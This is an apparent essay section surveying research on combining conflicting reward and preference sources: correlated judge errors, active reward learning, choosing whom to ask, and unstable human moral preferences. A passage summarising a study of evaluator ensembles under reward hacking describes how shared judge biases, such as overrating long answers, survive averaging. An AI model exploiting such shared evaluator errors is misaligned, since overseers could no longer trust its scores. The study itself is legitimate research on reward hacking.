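With three or more sources, even knowing the correlation between each pair's errors isn't enough to determine how often all of them are wrong together. Suppose three sources are each wrong 10% of the time and no two of them have correlated errors. All three could still be wrong together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of questions, or 0 to 14 errors per 1,000 unanimous answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and tests it on competition mathematics. All 67 models in the study failed together on 5.2% of the problems, while their pairwise correlations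 predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, and models that all fail needn't give the same wrong answer.

### Why the judges' scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors survive averaging. In their model, a judge's score is the true quality of a response, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, and their offsets are the same. Then:

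variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)/J × ρ)

expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)/J × (1 − ρ)

Disagreement here means the variance of the judges' scores around their average. If five judges each have error variance σ² = 1 and their errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, the average has an error variance of 0.6 and the expected disagreement is 0.4. If their errors are independent, the error variance falls to 0.2 and the expected disagreement rises to 0.8. The panel with correlated errors is therefore less reliable, even though its judges disagree less.

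They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify the shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better.

Their main theorem covers a system that draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. Compared with the truly best of the K responses, the expected loss in quality is at most:

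2 × √(2 × v × ln K)

For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the average error. More generally, the theorem requires a v that limits how often large errors occur. With v = 0.6, the limit on the loss is 4.1 for 32 responses and 5.8 for 1,024. With independent judges and v = 0.2, the limits are 2.4 and 3.3. Choosing among more responses raises the limit, and shared error raises it further. Actual losses can be much smaller. In the researchers' simulations with normal errors, the average loss never exceeded 12% of the limit.

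Afrin and Shihab then tested five AI judges on grade-school maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the judges' scores decided which one to keep. The researchers compared all 31 panels that five judges can form. The full panel picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It still picked a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers.

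The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one task, with a weak model that solved 3% of the items, and that the theorem may fail when training keeps adapting a model to its judges. They derived a test that uses outside checks to certify a limit on the error of the average. With 80 pairs of answers, the test gave no useful limit, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on its average reward approaches the result of training on the mean of all the reward models it could have included. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the ensemble's size. If that mean is biased, enlarging the ensemble brings training closer to the biased result.

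### Agreement among criteria and agreement among people

Pan and colleagues, who built TradeoffBench, also tested, without a language model, how well agreement predicts human verdicts. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four raters compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also give an overall verdict. The researchers applied TradeoffBench's cautious rule, which gives no winner when the criteria conflict.

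The test covered 2,707 cases in which the rater had a clear overall preference and the rule picked a winner both from that rater's own scores and from the average scores of the other three raters. The rule contradicted the rater's verdict in 16 cases (0.6%) when it used the rater's own scores and in 780 (28.8%) when it used the other raters' average. Averaging does not explain the gap. In a similar test on 2,175 cases, the rule contradicted the verdict 29.9% of the time with a single other rater's scores, compared with 0.55% with the rater's own.

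In both versions, the rule names a winner only when no criterion opposes it. The versions differ only in whose scores they use. Agreement among criteria is therefore strong evidence of what someone prefers if that person scored the criteria, and much weaker evidence if someone else did. If a system has only other people's scores, it may be wrong about what Alice prefers more than a quarter of the time, even when the criteria don't conflict.

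The 0.6% may make the criteria look more predictive than they are, because a rater who already prefers one response may score the criteria to match. The test also doesn't show how often a rater would disagree with three others who all agreed.

The earlier test of declared trade-offs used HUMAINE, a larger dataset in which the cautious rule decided 78% of 30,425 comparisons. Decisions that needed a declared trade-off contradicted the raters more often than the rule's own decisions did. Another test, on MultiPref, used up to four of each rater's earlier verdicts on conflicting criteria to infer which weightings fitted that person. The researchers then decided new conflicts whenever all those weightings favoured the same response. These decisions contradicted the rater 15% of the time, so agreement that depends on inferred weights deserves much less trust.

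Annotators often go against written principles even when the principles agree. Buyl and colleagues call a choice arbitrary if at least one principle favours one response, none favours the other, and the annotator picks the other. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, annotators did this in 28.9% of the cases when the principles agreed. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, the rate was 14.4% for overall preferences, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Reward models went against the consensus somewhat less often than annotators in HH-RLHF (21% to 23%) and about as often in PKU-SafeRLHF (13% to 18%).

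"Arbitrary" seems too harsh a word for all of this. Some annotators may have clicked carelessly, but others may have cared about something missing from the 21 principles, or read a principle differently from GPT-4o, which judged what each principle favoured. GPT-4o departed from the consensus in fewer than 1% of cases. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. GPT-4o's low rate mostly shows that it agrees with its own judgements of the principles, as the raters in MultiPref agreed with their own scores.

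### What each view should concede

The product rule treats sources as independent, so it overstates how much a second source adds when the two share errors. If one source is right 90% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct are 9 to 1. Agreement from an equally accurate, independent source raises the odds to 81 to 1, but if the second source repeats the first one's answer half the time, agreement raises them only to about 16 to 1. MAVRL's corruption test made sources noisier without giving them a common bias, so it doesn't address this problem. A modeller could add a shared error to the likelihoods, but would need outside evidence to estimate its size.

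Adding rewards has a similar weakness. If two reward models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same annotators, giving each a weight of 1 is close to using one of them with a weight of 2. Designers should look for such duplicates before they set the weights.

The strong informativeness requirement relies most heavily on agreement, because it gives zero probability to rewards that contradict what the sources agree on. The cooking experiment never gave both inputs the same mistake, so it could not show how much harm this does. If agreement is wrong 6% of the time, zero is too low. The evidence on shared errors is a good reason to prefer the softer version that Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked for.

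Leaving conflicts open doesn't ensure that everyone affected is consulted. A system that asks only when its scores conflict can still overrule people whose scores it never collected. But distrusting all agreement would also be a mistake, since ensembles did outperform single reward models, and a robot that asked about soap before every wash would annoy people.

### When to check agreed points

A check on an agreed point is worth its cost if:

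probability that the agreement is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the check

This assumes the check gives the right answer in time to prevent the mistake. For a check to be worthwhile at an error rate of 1.2%, the mistake has to be 82 times as bad as the interruption. At 6%, it has to be about 17 times as bad, and at 10%, ten times. If a question takes Alice half a minute, a check at the 6% rate is worthwhile when the mistake would waste more than about eight minutes of her time. The harm from repeated mistakes adds up, so a rule the robot will follow every day is worth checking sooner than a one-off choice. A step it can't undo is also worth checking, since nobody can correct it later.

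Reviewers should usually check contested cases first. In HUMAINE, a simple equal-weight rule picked 26,710 winners, of which 2,222 did not win under every weighting in the declared range of trade-offs. These contested winners included 263 of the rule's 487 errors, so a reviewer would find about one error in every 8 checks, compared with about one in every 109 among the remaining winners. But a system that never checked the remaining winners would miss 224 errors, nearly half the total.

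Checking a small random sample of points where the sources agree can show whether more checks are worthwhile. In the earlier example, 200 checks would find about 2 errors on average if the two sources were independent, and about 12 if they shared half their draws. This takes far fewer checks than the certificate of Afrin and Shihab because it estimates only the average error rate and guarantees nothing about the extreme cases that a search might find. The sample should therefore come from what the system plans to do after training, since training can lead it to new mistakes.

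Errors by the checker can distort the result. Suppose 12 of 1,000 agreed points are wrong and the checker is independently wrong 5% of the time. The checks would flag about 61 points, roughly as many as if the sources shared half their draws. Afrin and Shihab prove a similar result for scores, where random noise in the outside standard can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. Their remedy is a second standard whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the yes-or-no case, a second independent check of the 61 flagged points would leave about 13 still flagged.

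A checker who shares the sources' mistake would confirm it. If nobody in a household knows that soap damages cast iron, asking them more often won't reveal the problem, but reading the manufacturer's instructions might.

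## Choosing questions that target the conflict

When its sources conflict, a system can ask a person questions, but people will answer only a limited number. Choosing the most useful questions is called active reward learning. The choice depends on the combined distribution, because a question is useful only if its answer could change that distribution.

### What the combined distribution leaves to ask

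The usual measure of a question is its information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward on average. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, written H. For a question with two possible answers of probability p and 1 − p:

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a 95% certainty has 0.29 bits, and a full certainty has none. The information gain of a question is:

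information gain = H(answer) − average over reward functions R of H(answer, given R)

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is to the system. The second is how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the true reward. If Alice would toss a coin between two options whatever her reward function, both terms equal 1 bit, and the system learns nothing about her reward from the answer. The best questions have answers that the system can't predict but the person can give reliably.

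The robot doesn't ask questions on which the sources agree, because the gain from asking is zero. In the earlier soap example, every reward in the distribution predicts the same answer, so the robot would learn nothing by asking.

No answer can restore a reward outside the support, but a few answers can make a reward likely if it starts with even a small probability. Suppose the softer version of the informativeness requirement had left a 5% probability on rewards that keep soap off the cast-iron pan. If Alice answers correctly 95% of the time, one "no soap" answer from her raises that probability to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 95%.

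### Information and its value for a decision

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the need for intermediate trade-offs with an assistant booking a flight for Alice. Four flights are available: $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, which suggests weights of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour. Her past bookings favour cheap flights, which suggests the reverse weights.

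Dividing these weights by 10 puts both sources on one scale, where c is the weight on price:

total cost = c × dollars + (1 − c) × hours

Her words give c = 0.1 and her bookings give c = 0.9. Suppose the assistant considers every value in between equally likely, so c is 0.5 on average.

| Flight | Total cost | Average before asking | Best choice when c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 9 − 8c | 5.00 | above 0.80 |
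| $2, 5 hours | 5 − 3c | 3.50 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| $6, 2 hours | 2 + 4c | 4.00 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| $9, 1 hour | 1 + 8c | 5.00 | below 0.25 |

If the assistant asks Alice nothing, it should book the $2 flight, at an expected cost of 3.50. Now suppose it can ask her to compare two flights, and she always answers correctly.

If it asks about the first and last flights, she picks the $1 flight when c is above 0.5, because 9 − 8c is then less than 1 + 8c. Both answers are equally likely, so her answer provides 1 bit of information.

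- If she picks the $9 flight, c lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and averages 0.3. The $6 flight is then best, at 2 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.20.
- If she picks the $1 flight, c averages 0.7. The $2 flight is then best, at 5 − 3 × 0.7 = 2.90.

The expected cost after this question is the average of the two, 3.05.

If the assistant asks about the middle two flights instead, Alice picks the $2 flight when c is above 3/7 (about 0.43). The probability of this is 59%, so the question provides slightly less information, 0.98 bits.

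- If she picks the $6 flight, c averages 0.264, and that flight costs 3.06.
- If she picks the $2 flight, c averages 0.664, and that flight costs 3.01.

The expected cost is 0.41 × 3.06 + 0.59 × 3.01 = 3.03. The question with less information leads to a slightly better decision.

The reason is that the assistant books one of the middle two flights after either question, so all it needs to know is whether c is above 0.43. The answer about the first and last flights divides the range at 0.5. When c is between 0.43 and 0.5, the assistant therefore books the $6 flight although the $2 flight is better. The decision value of a question captures this directly:

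decision value = expected score of the best action after the answer − expected score of the best action now

Here the score is the negative of the total cost, so the two questions are worth 0.45 and 0.47. Knowing c exactly would be worth 0.56, so one well-chosen question provides most of the possible gain.

The ranking depends on Alice answering perfectly. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, the first and last flights are easier for her to compare than the middle two, because their costs usually differ by more. Asking about the first and last flights then gains 0.63 bits and cuts the expected cost to 3.11, while asking about the middle two gains 0.29 bits and cuts it only to 3.24. A question at the exact point where the decision changes tends to be hard to answer, because the options there are about equally good.

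Information gain and decision value can differ far more than in this example. A robot about to bake a cake could gain a full bit of information by asking whether Alice wants a blue or a white wall, but the answer would not help it bake the cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore suggest that future methods will need to make questions relevant and timely.

The range of c matters more than the choice of question. Suppose the assistant keeps only the two original rewards, c = 0.1 and c = 0.9, with even odds, and Alice's true c is 0.5. Without asking, it books the $2 flight, which costs her 3.50. If it asks her to compare the first and last flights, she is indifferent and picks either one. Her answer makes the assistant sure of one of the two values, and it books a flight that costs her 5.00. Asking makes the result worse because the assistant has ruled out her true reward from the start.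 Multitask Inverse Reward Design has a similar gap, because it nearly rules out the middle flights.

### From reducing uncertainty to finding a good policy

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues made an early attempt to choose questions about hand-written rewards in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018). A designer sees several candidate reward functions and says which one works best in the training environment. The method selects the candidates whose comparison should be most informative, and uses inverse reward design to interpret the answer. Choosing a reward from a short list is easier than writing one. But as in the earlier lava example, the designer's choices can't reveal the weight on anything missing from the training environment.

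*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) focuses on finding the best policy rather than learning the whole reward. In its example, a robot has four steps to collect food and can ask a person to rate each item. Only two routes could plausibly be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward equally well would ask about all four items.

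Information-directed reward learning (IDRL) finds such questions in three steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and compute the best policy for each. These are the policies that could still turn out to be best.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that gives the most information about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking which policy is best instead. They rejected this partly because it wastes questions on distinguishing between policies that score almost the same. In the flight example, finding out whether c is 0.42 or 0.44 would settle which flight is best but save Alice almost nothing.

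The researchers tested IDRL with simulated answers. In one task, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the method could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows, for two robot bodies, how far the resulting policy fell short of one trained on the true reward.

| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
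| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain did no better than choosing at random, because both methods asked about parts of the corridor that didn't matter for the policy. IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward overall. On a simple driving task, it did only slightly better than information gain. On a set of standard control tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few of them.

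It also took about 40 hours to run on the corridor tasks, compared with 2 to 3 hours for the simpler methods. The extra computation makes sense if human time is the scarce resource. A more serious limit is that the questions are chosen for only one environment. A robot that never asked about the pear has learned nothing useful about pears when it moves to a kitchen where it can reach one. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across many environments.

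### Asking for the exchange rate between sources

Unlike these methods, *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) starts from sources that conflict: demonstrators who pursue different goals. It first learns a separate reward function from each demonstrator. It then asks a person to compare pairs of behaviours, and uses the answers to learn how much weight each reward should get.

The result is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that come from answers to questions instead of a designer's guess. The method keeps a distribution over the weights, trains the system on the average weights, asks a question, updates the distribution and trains again. Before adding the rewards, it divides each one by the total that a policy imitating the corresponding demonstrator achieves. Otherwise, a reward with large values could make a single answer rule out most of the possible weights.

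In the first test, six people are lost in a burning building and an agent can either escort them out or use a fire extinguisher. The designers wrote the reward for fighting the fire and used 50 simulated demonstrations to learn the reward for helping people. A simulated person then preferred whichever behaviour saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties. After 10 questions, the agent consistently saved everyone but spent less time on the fire than it could have. After 25, its behaviour closely matched the simulated person's priorities.

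The second test had a real conflict. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people, another came from an agent that cleaned floors, and a hand-written reward favoured delivering packages. Both demonstrators avoided breaking vases. In separate runs of 25 questions each, the researchers asked for different ratios of the three goals and obtained policies that spread across the possible trade-offs.

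MORAL asks about the right thing, since the demonstrations already show how to help and how to clean, and only the balance between them is missing. Its way of choosing questions is weaker. It picks the pair of behaviours for which even the less helpful answer would remove as much of the distribution as possible:

score = the smaller of the predicted probabilities of the two answers

A comparison between two identical behaviours gets the highest possible score, 0.5, because the person would have to guess, but the answer would give no information. Lindner and colleagues tried a similar rule on comparisons and found that it often got stuck. Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the uncertainty that comes from guessing.

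The method also can't produce every behaviour a person might want, only trade-offs that some weighted sum of the learned rewards would produce, and it relies on those rewards being right. Whoever answers the questions decides how much each demonstrator's goal counts, so if two demonstrators want different things, one person's 25 answers set the trade-off for both.

### Asking about what the teaching missed

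Two 2026 papers by Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu at MIT deal with a robot that has to work out where the teaching it received was poor. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or found it too hard to keep track of everything at once.

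The researchers model this by giving every feature its own rationality parameter:

P(path) ∝ exp(sum over features of βᵢ × weightᵢ × feature totalᵢ)

If βᵢ is near zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever the weight on that feature. They look the same again if the weight itself is near zero, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't show whether the demonstrator isn't paying attention to the feature or doesn't care about it.

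The variance of features across demonstrations shows which ones are in doubt, because people hold a feature fairly steady only when they are attending to it. The robot compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulated demonstrations, some that pursued the feature and some that ignored it. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely set of neglected features. Features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple, also vary a lot, so a language model removes them first.

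The robot names what it is unsure about, for example "how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the features it named and a low β to the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulation, the robot started with 10 demonstrations and asked for up to five more. With one neglected feature, the method beat both ways of picking features at random in all four cases. With two, the size of the advantage depended on which features were neglected.

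Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they received no guidance, watched the robot's current best attempt, or were told which feature the robot was unsure about. The quality of the paths chosen using the learned reward, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when people were told about the uncertain feature. It fell by 0.018 when they received no guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot's attempt.

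Most of that difference came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the separate β values, the score fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When all three conditions used separate β values, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation mainly justifies the weighting, because the robot can reasonably assume that people attended to a feature it had just named. People who only watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the problem.

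#### Correcting the belief before asking

Asking for more demonstrations gives the hard part back to the person who already struggled with it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, the robot asks for comparisons instead. It uses the same diagnosis to change its belief about the reward before the first question:

- For features the person taught well, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
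- For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it concentrates its belief near zero.

The robot then chooses comparisons by ordinary information gain. Because it is now uncertain mainly about the neglected features, the most informative comparisons are between paths that differ in those features. The robot can also tell the person to focus on those features, in which case it assumes that the other features did not affect the answer.

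The simulations used a robot arm in two scenes, one with a stove and one with a laptop and coffee. They covered every choice of one or two neglected features, for a total of 20 cases. The standard method kept the belief from the demonstrations and chose questions by information gain. The corrected belief scored higher than the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and the direction the robot pointed a utensil.

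Correcting the belief also worked better than aiming questions at the neglected features while keeping the original belief, because without the correction, the first answers had to undo confident mistakes from the demonstrations. Correcting only the irrelevant features also helped less. These results support the argument for widening uncertainty before asking, though in these tests the robot widened it only where it had a reason to doubt the teaching.

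The correction did harm when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, because it threw away good information and started with a lower score. In simulations with explanations where only one feature was neglected, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about one feature gave no information about how to balance it against the rest. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

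In the user study, 12 people answered 10 comparisons per task in the coffee scene. The researchers varied whether the robot corrected its belief and whether it explained what to attend to. Each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, but participants didn't clearly prefer them, and one said they liked balancing the features on their own.

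Every condition in this study used the true diagnosis, so the results don't show how well the method works when a robot has to find the neglected features itself. The researchers also told participants what they should want. Alice has no such instructions, and part of her difficulty may be that she hasn't decided what she wants.

Neither paper tests two sources that conflict, but the correction would be easy to adapt. A robot could keep its belief about the weights on which Alice's words and choices agree, flatten it where they conflict, and choose questions by information gain. The flattened range would need to be wide enough to include the truth when it lies between the two sources, as in the flight example. The robot would also keep any mistake the sources share, because it would treat agreement as a sign of good teaching.

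### Is disagreement a good guide?

Asking wherever sources disagree is simpler than computing information gain, but it can waste questions on disagreements that don't affect the outcome or are easy to correct without asking anyone.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested it on a related problem. An AI system scores a document on several aspects, and a person can check only some of them. In a linear model, the value of checking one aspect is:

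value = (relevance to the outcome)² × leftover variance

The leftover variance is the variance in human scores that the AI's scores don't predict. Suppose the AI always scores clarity two points too high. Subtracting two points fixes this large disagreement, so a human check adds nothing. Now suppose the AI gives every paper 6 for originality, while people give half of them 5 and half 7. The disagreement is only one point, but you can't tell from the AI's scores which papers are more original, so a human check is valuable if originality affects the outcome.

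Tan and colleagues tested this on 3,408 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021. Three inexpensive language models scored each paper on ten aspects, and the task was to predict the average reviewer score on a scale of 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini's scores alone, the average error was about 0.70. Adding human judgements on the three aspects the formula chose reduced it to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 with human judgements on all ten.

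Choosing two aspects by predicted disagreement gave errors 0.08 to 0.14 higher than choosing them with the formula. Choosing by relevance alone was even worse in many cases, and significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. A highly relevant aspect may not be worth checking if the AI's scores already predict what a person would say.

The formula chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, originality, and significance. A fixed list of those three would have done just as well, so adapting the questions to each paper had no benefit here. The human judgements also came from old reviews rather than new answers. A language model extracted them from the same reviews whose scores the method had to predict. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, the formula still recovered most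 of the benefit of a full review.

Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed ethics, so the human scores for it hardly varied and the formula never selected it. Any method that looks for variation in past answers will miss rare problems, even serious ones. Tan and colleagues recommend that the responsible institution name aspects such as ethics in advance and always have a person check them. In their data, this added one check and hardly changed the accuracy.

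Choosing questions by disagreement did better in a November 2026 experiment on training language models. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) used an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts need outside feedback. For each prompt, the language model writes 20 responses, and each reward model selects the one it scores highest. If the selections are widely spread, an outside judge compares two of the responses. Otherwise, the ensemble labels a pair. The threshold for using the outside judge adapts to each batch of prompts.

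The method matched or beat its closest competitor while using far fewer outside judgements. The quality scores below are win rates on a standard benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | AERO: score | AERO: judgements | Closest competitor: score | Closest competitor: judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.3 | 31,500 | 14.2 | 45,300 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4 | 18,300 | 44.4 | 27,300 |
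| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.7 | 27,300 | 11.5 | 45,300 |

Singhal and colleagues also tried choosing the same share of prompts for the judge at random. Choosing by disagreement did better at every share they compared, so the improvement didn't come merely from asking the judge less often.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Tan and colleagues predicted the gap between an AI's score and a person's, which includes errors that a simple correction would fix. In *AERO*, the reward models vote on which response is best. If they give very different scores but rank the same response first, the vote is unanimous and the system doesn't ask a question. Their disagreement is therefore closer to uncertainty about a decision. The stress tests of model specifications fall in between, since faults were more likely where disagreement was strong, but most such cases showed no sign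 of one.

AERO has not yet been tested on the hardest cases. Its outside judge was another reward model that always gave the same answer to the same question, so the experiment included no human noise and no conflict of values. When the reward models make the same mistake, they agree, so the system trains on the wrong label without asking the judge.

AERO also drops pairs for which the reward models predict a roughly even preference, between about 29% and 71%, because it treats them as too ambiguous to learn from. When feedback comes from many people, an even split may instead mean that they want different things, as in the earlier survey of US adults. If the reward models had learned those preferences accurately, AERO would discard the most evenly split cases, even though someone ought to decide them.

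### Whom to ask

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that chooses which person to ask, whereas all the methods so far choose the question. The paper assumes that the teachers share one reward function but differ in β, and that the system knows each β. Before every comparison, the system asks the teacher whose answer should bring its belief about the reward function closest to the truth.

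The most rational teacher is often the wrong choice, because mistakes give information about how far apart two options are, as the earlier example of noisy comparisons showed. A small calculation with two cases shows when this matters. In the first case, the system knows that two options differ by one point but not which is better. In the second, it knows which is better but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2 points.

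| What the system needs to learn | Gain from a careful teacher (β = 10) | Gain from a less careful one (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better | 1.00 bits | 0.16 bits |
| How much better it is | 0.003 bits | 0.067 bits |

One answer from the careful teacher is enough to show which option is better. But it gives almost no information about the size of the gap between the options, because this teacher picks the better one more than 99% of the time whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. The less careful teacher's answers are more informative about the size, because that teacher picks the better option 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2.

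Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of restaurant recommendations, with 21 teachers whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Their method began with the more rational teachers and moved to less rational ones as its belief about the order became more certain. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than always asking the most rational teacher or picking one at random. They also proved that the belief eventually converges on the true reward, but only if the initial belief gives that reward a nonzero probability.

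This advantage does not justify seeking out less careful teachers, because it depends on knowing β and on mistakes following the assumed formula, and each of their answers still gives little information. If the system only has to choose between the two options, it only needs to know which one ranks higher, and the careful teacher is better for that.

The assumption that all teachers share one reward is the larger problem when sources conflict. If a system estimated β from how often each teacher agrees with the others, a person with unusual but consistent tastes would look careless. Barnett and colleagues leave the case of teachers with different rewards to future work.

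Whom to ask depends on what the conflict is about. If Alice's words and choices disagree about her own breakfast, Alice should decide. But suppose the helper and the cleaner in MORAL's second test were two members of a household. If the system asked only the one whose answers would be more informative, it would be using a statistical criterion to decide whose wishes count. Both have a claim to be asked, even if the system can already predict their answers.

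## Whether people can answer the questions on which sources conflict

A question about a conflict is often as hard for the person as for the system. If Alice talks about toast but orders cake, she may not know what she wants, and asking her to choose forces her to decide on the spot. Most methods for choosing questions, however, treat her answer as a noisy measurement of a preference she already has.

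Research on who should receive a donated kidney suggests that people don't always answer the same question the same way. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Boerstler and colleagues in which people compared 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. Six pairs appeared in every session. On some of these, participants changed their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and their answers varied more on pairs they found difficult. Many participants also gave the patients' features different weights from one session to the next.

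Researchers interviewed 20 people about such choices for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). One participant had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependant, and one who would live 20 more years and had none. "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision," the participant said. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts for signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth. Eighteen of the 20 people showed at least one sign, and eight did so on two or more of their three comparisons.

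### When chosen questions beat random ones

Keswani and colleagues used simulations to test whether choosing questions still helps when moral preferences are this unsettled. They compared two methods of choosing questions against asking random ones. The Bayesian method selects the comparison with the greatest information gain. The boundary method fits a line separating the comparisons answered one way from those answered the other, then selects the comparison closest to that line.

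Most of the simulated people scored patients by a weighted sum of features, and each answered up to 50 comparisons. The researchers checked how well the learned weights predicted each person's answers to 1,000 new comparisons, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people. With stable preferences, no noise and the right kind of model, both methods beat random questions in every case. The table shows the results when one of these assumptions failed.

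| What went wrong | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| After 10 answers, the person started using only their most important feature (5 features) | Bayesian method ahead again within 10 questions, boundary method slower to recover |
| The person switched to unrelated preferences (5 features) | Bayesian method ahead again within 20 questions |
| After 20 or 30 answers, the person started using only their most important feature (10 features) | Both methods level or behind for all remaining questions |
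| The person used if-then rules, but the model assumed a weighted sum | Bayesian method slightly ahead after 30 questions with many features, both methods level or behind with few |
| The person made random slips when answering | Bayesian method ahead even with heavy noise, boundary method level when noise was heavy |
| The person's weights varied from question to question | Both methods level for almost any amount of variation |

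Late changes in preferences cause the most harm because both methods base each question on earlier answers. If those answers reflect priorities the person has since dropped, the next questions will be about the wrong trade-offs. A designer could discard early answers or give them less weight, but would first need to know that preferences were likely to shift.

The last two rows matter most for normative conflicts. A person who makes mistakes still weighs the features the same way every time, but someone torn between two values, like the smoker who wishes to quit, may weigh the features differently from day to day. The smoker's case is closer to the last row, where choosing which questions to ask brought no benefit.

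*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), a study of heart transplants, put adaptive questions to real people. It compared adaptive with random questions only in simulation, with fixed preferences and error-free answers. The study's method needed about 40 comparisons to reach the target accuracy, while random questions failed to reach it within 250. This advantage is large, but it was found under the ideal conditions in which Keswani and colleagues also found one.

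### Why a forced choice hides a conflict

Flanigan and Si offer a model of what happens when someone can't decide. A person judges a decision rule by several priorities, each with its own authority. In the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups, someone might want the rule to save as many people as possible, protect their family, and avoid harming some groups disproportionately. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a choice between A and B, the model keeps the support for each side separate:

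support for A = sum of weight × strength over the priorities that favour A

support for B = sum of weight × strength over the priorities that favour B

The total support is the sum of the two, and the gap is the difference between them. A person is indifferent if the total is below a threshold, and conflicted if the total is high enough but the gap is less than a certain fraction of the total. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

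Suppose the trolley will hit either 1,000 strangers or the person's mother. Saving more people has a weight of 0.5, protecting family has a weight of 0.45, and both apply at full strength. The weights add up to 0.95 and differ by 0.05. If a clear preference requires a difference of at least a quarter of the total, or about 0.24, this person is conflicted.

Now suppose the trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and the only relevant priority is a mild dislike of litter, with a weight of 0.05. The total and the gap are both 0.05. If the threshold for the total is 0.25, this person is indifferent, because the total is below it.

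The noisily rational formula uses only the gap, so at β = 10 it predicts that the person picks the favoured option 62% of the time in both cases. A system that receives only forced answers therefore can't distinguish a painful dilemma from a trivial choice. Flanigan and Si prove that the standard models of comparisons are a special case of theirs, in which both thresholds are zero and each decision can be judged on every priority separately from the other decisions.

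### Priorities about the whole rule

The second condition often fails too. For example, someone who wants a rule to treat groups proportionately can't say whom to spare in one case without knowing whom the rule spares in the other cases.

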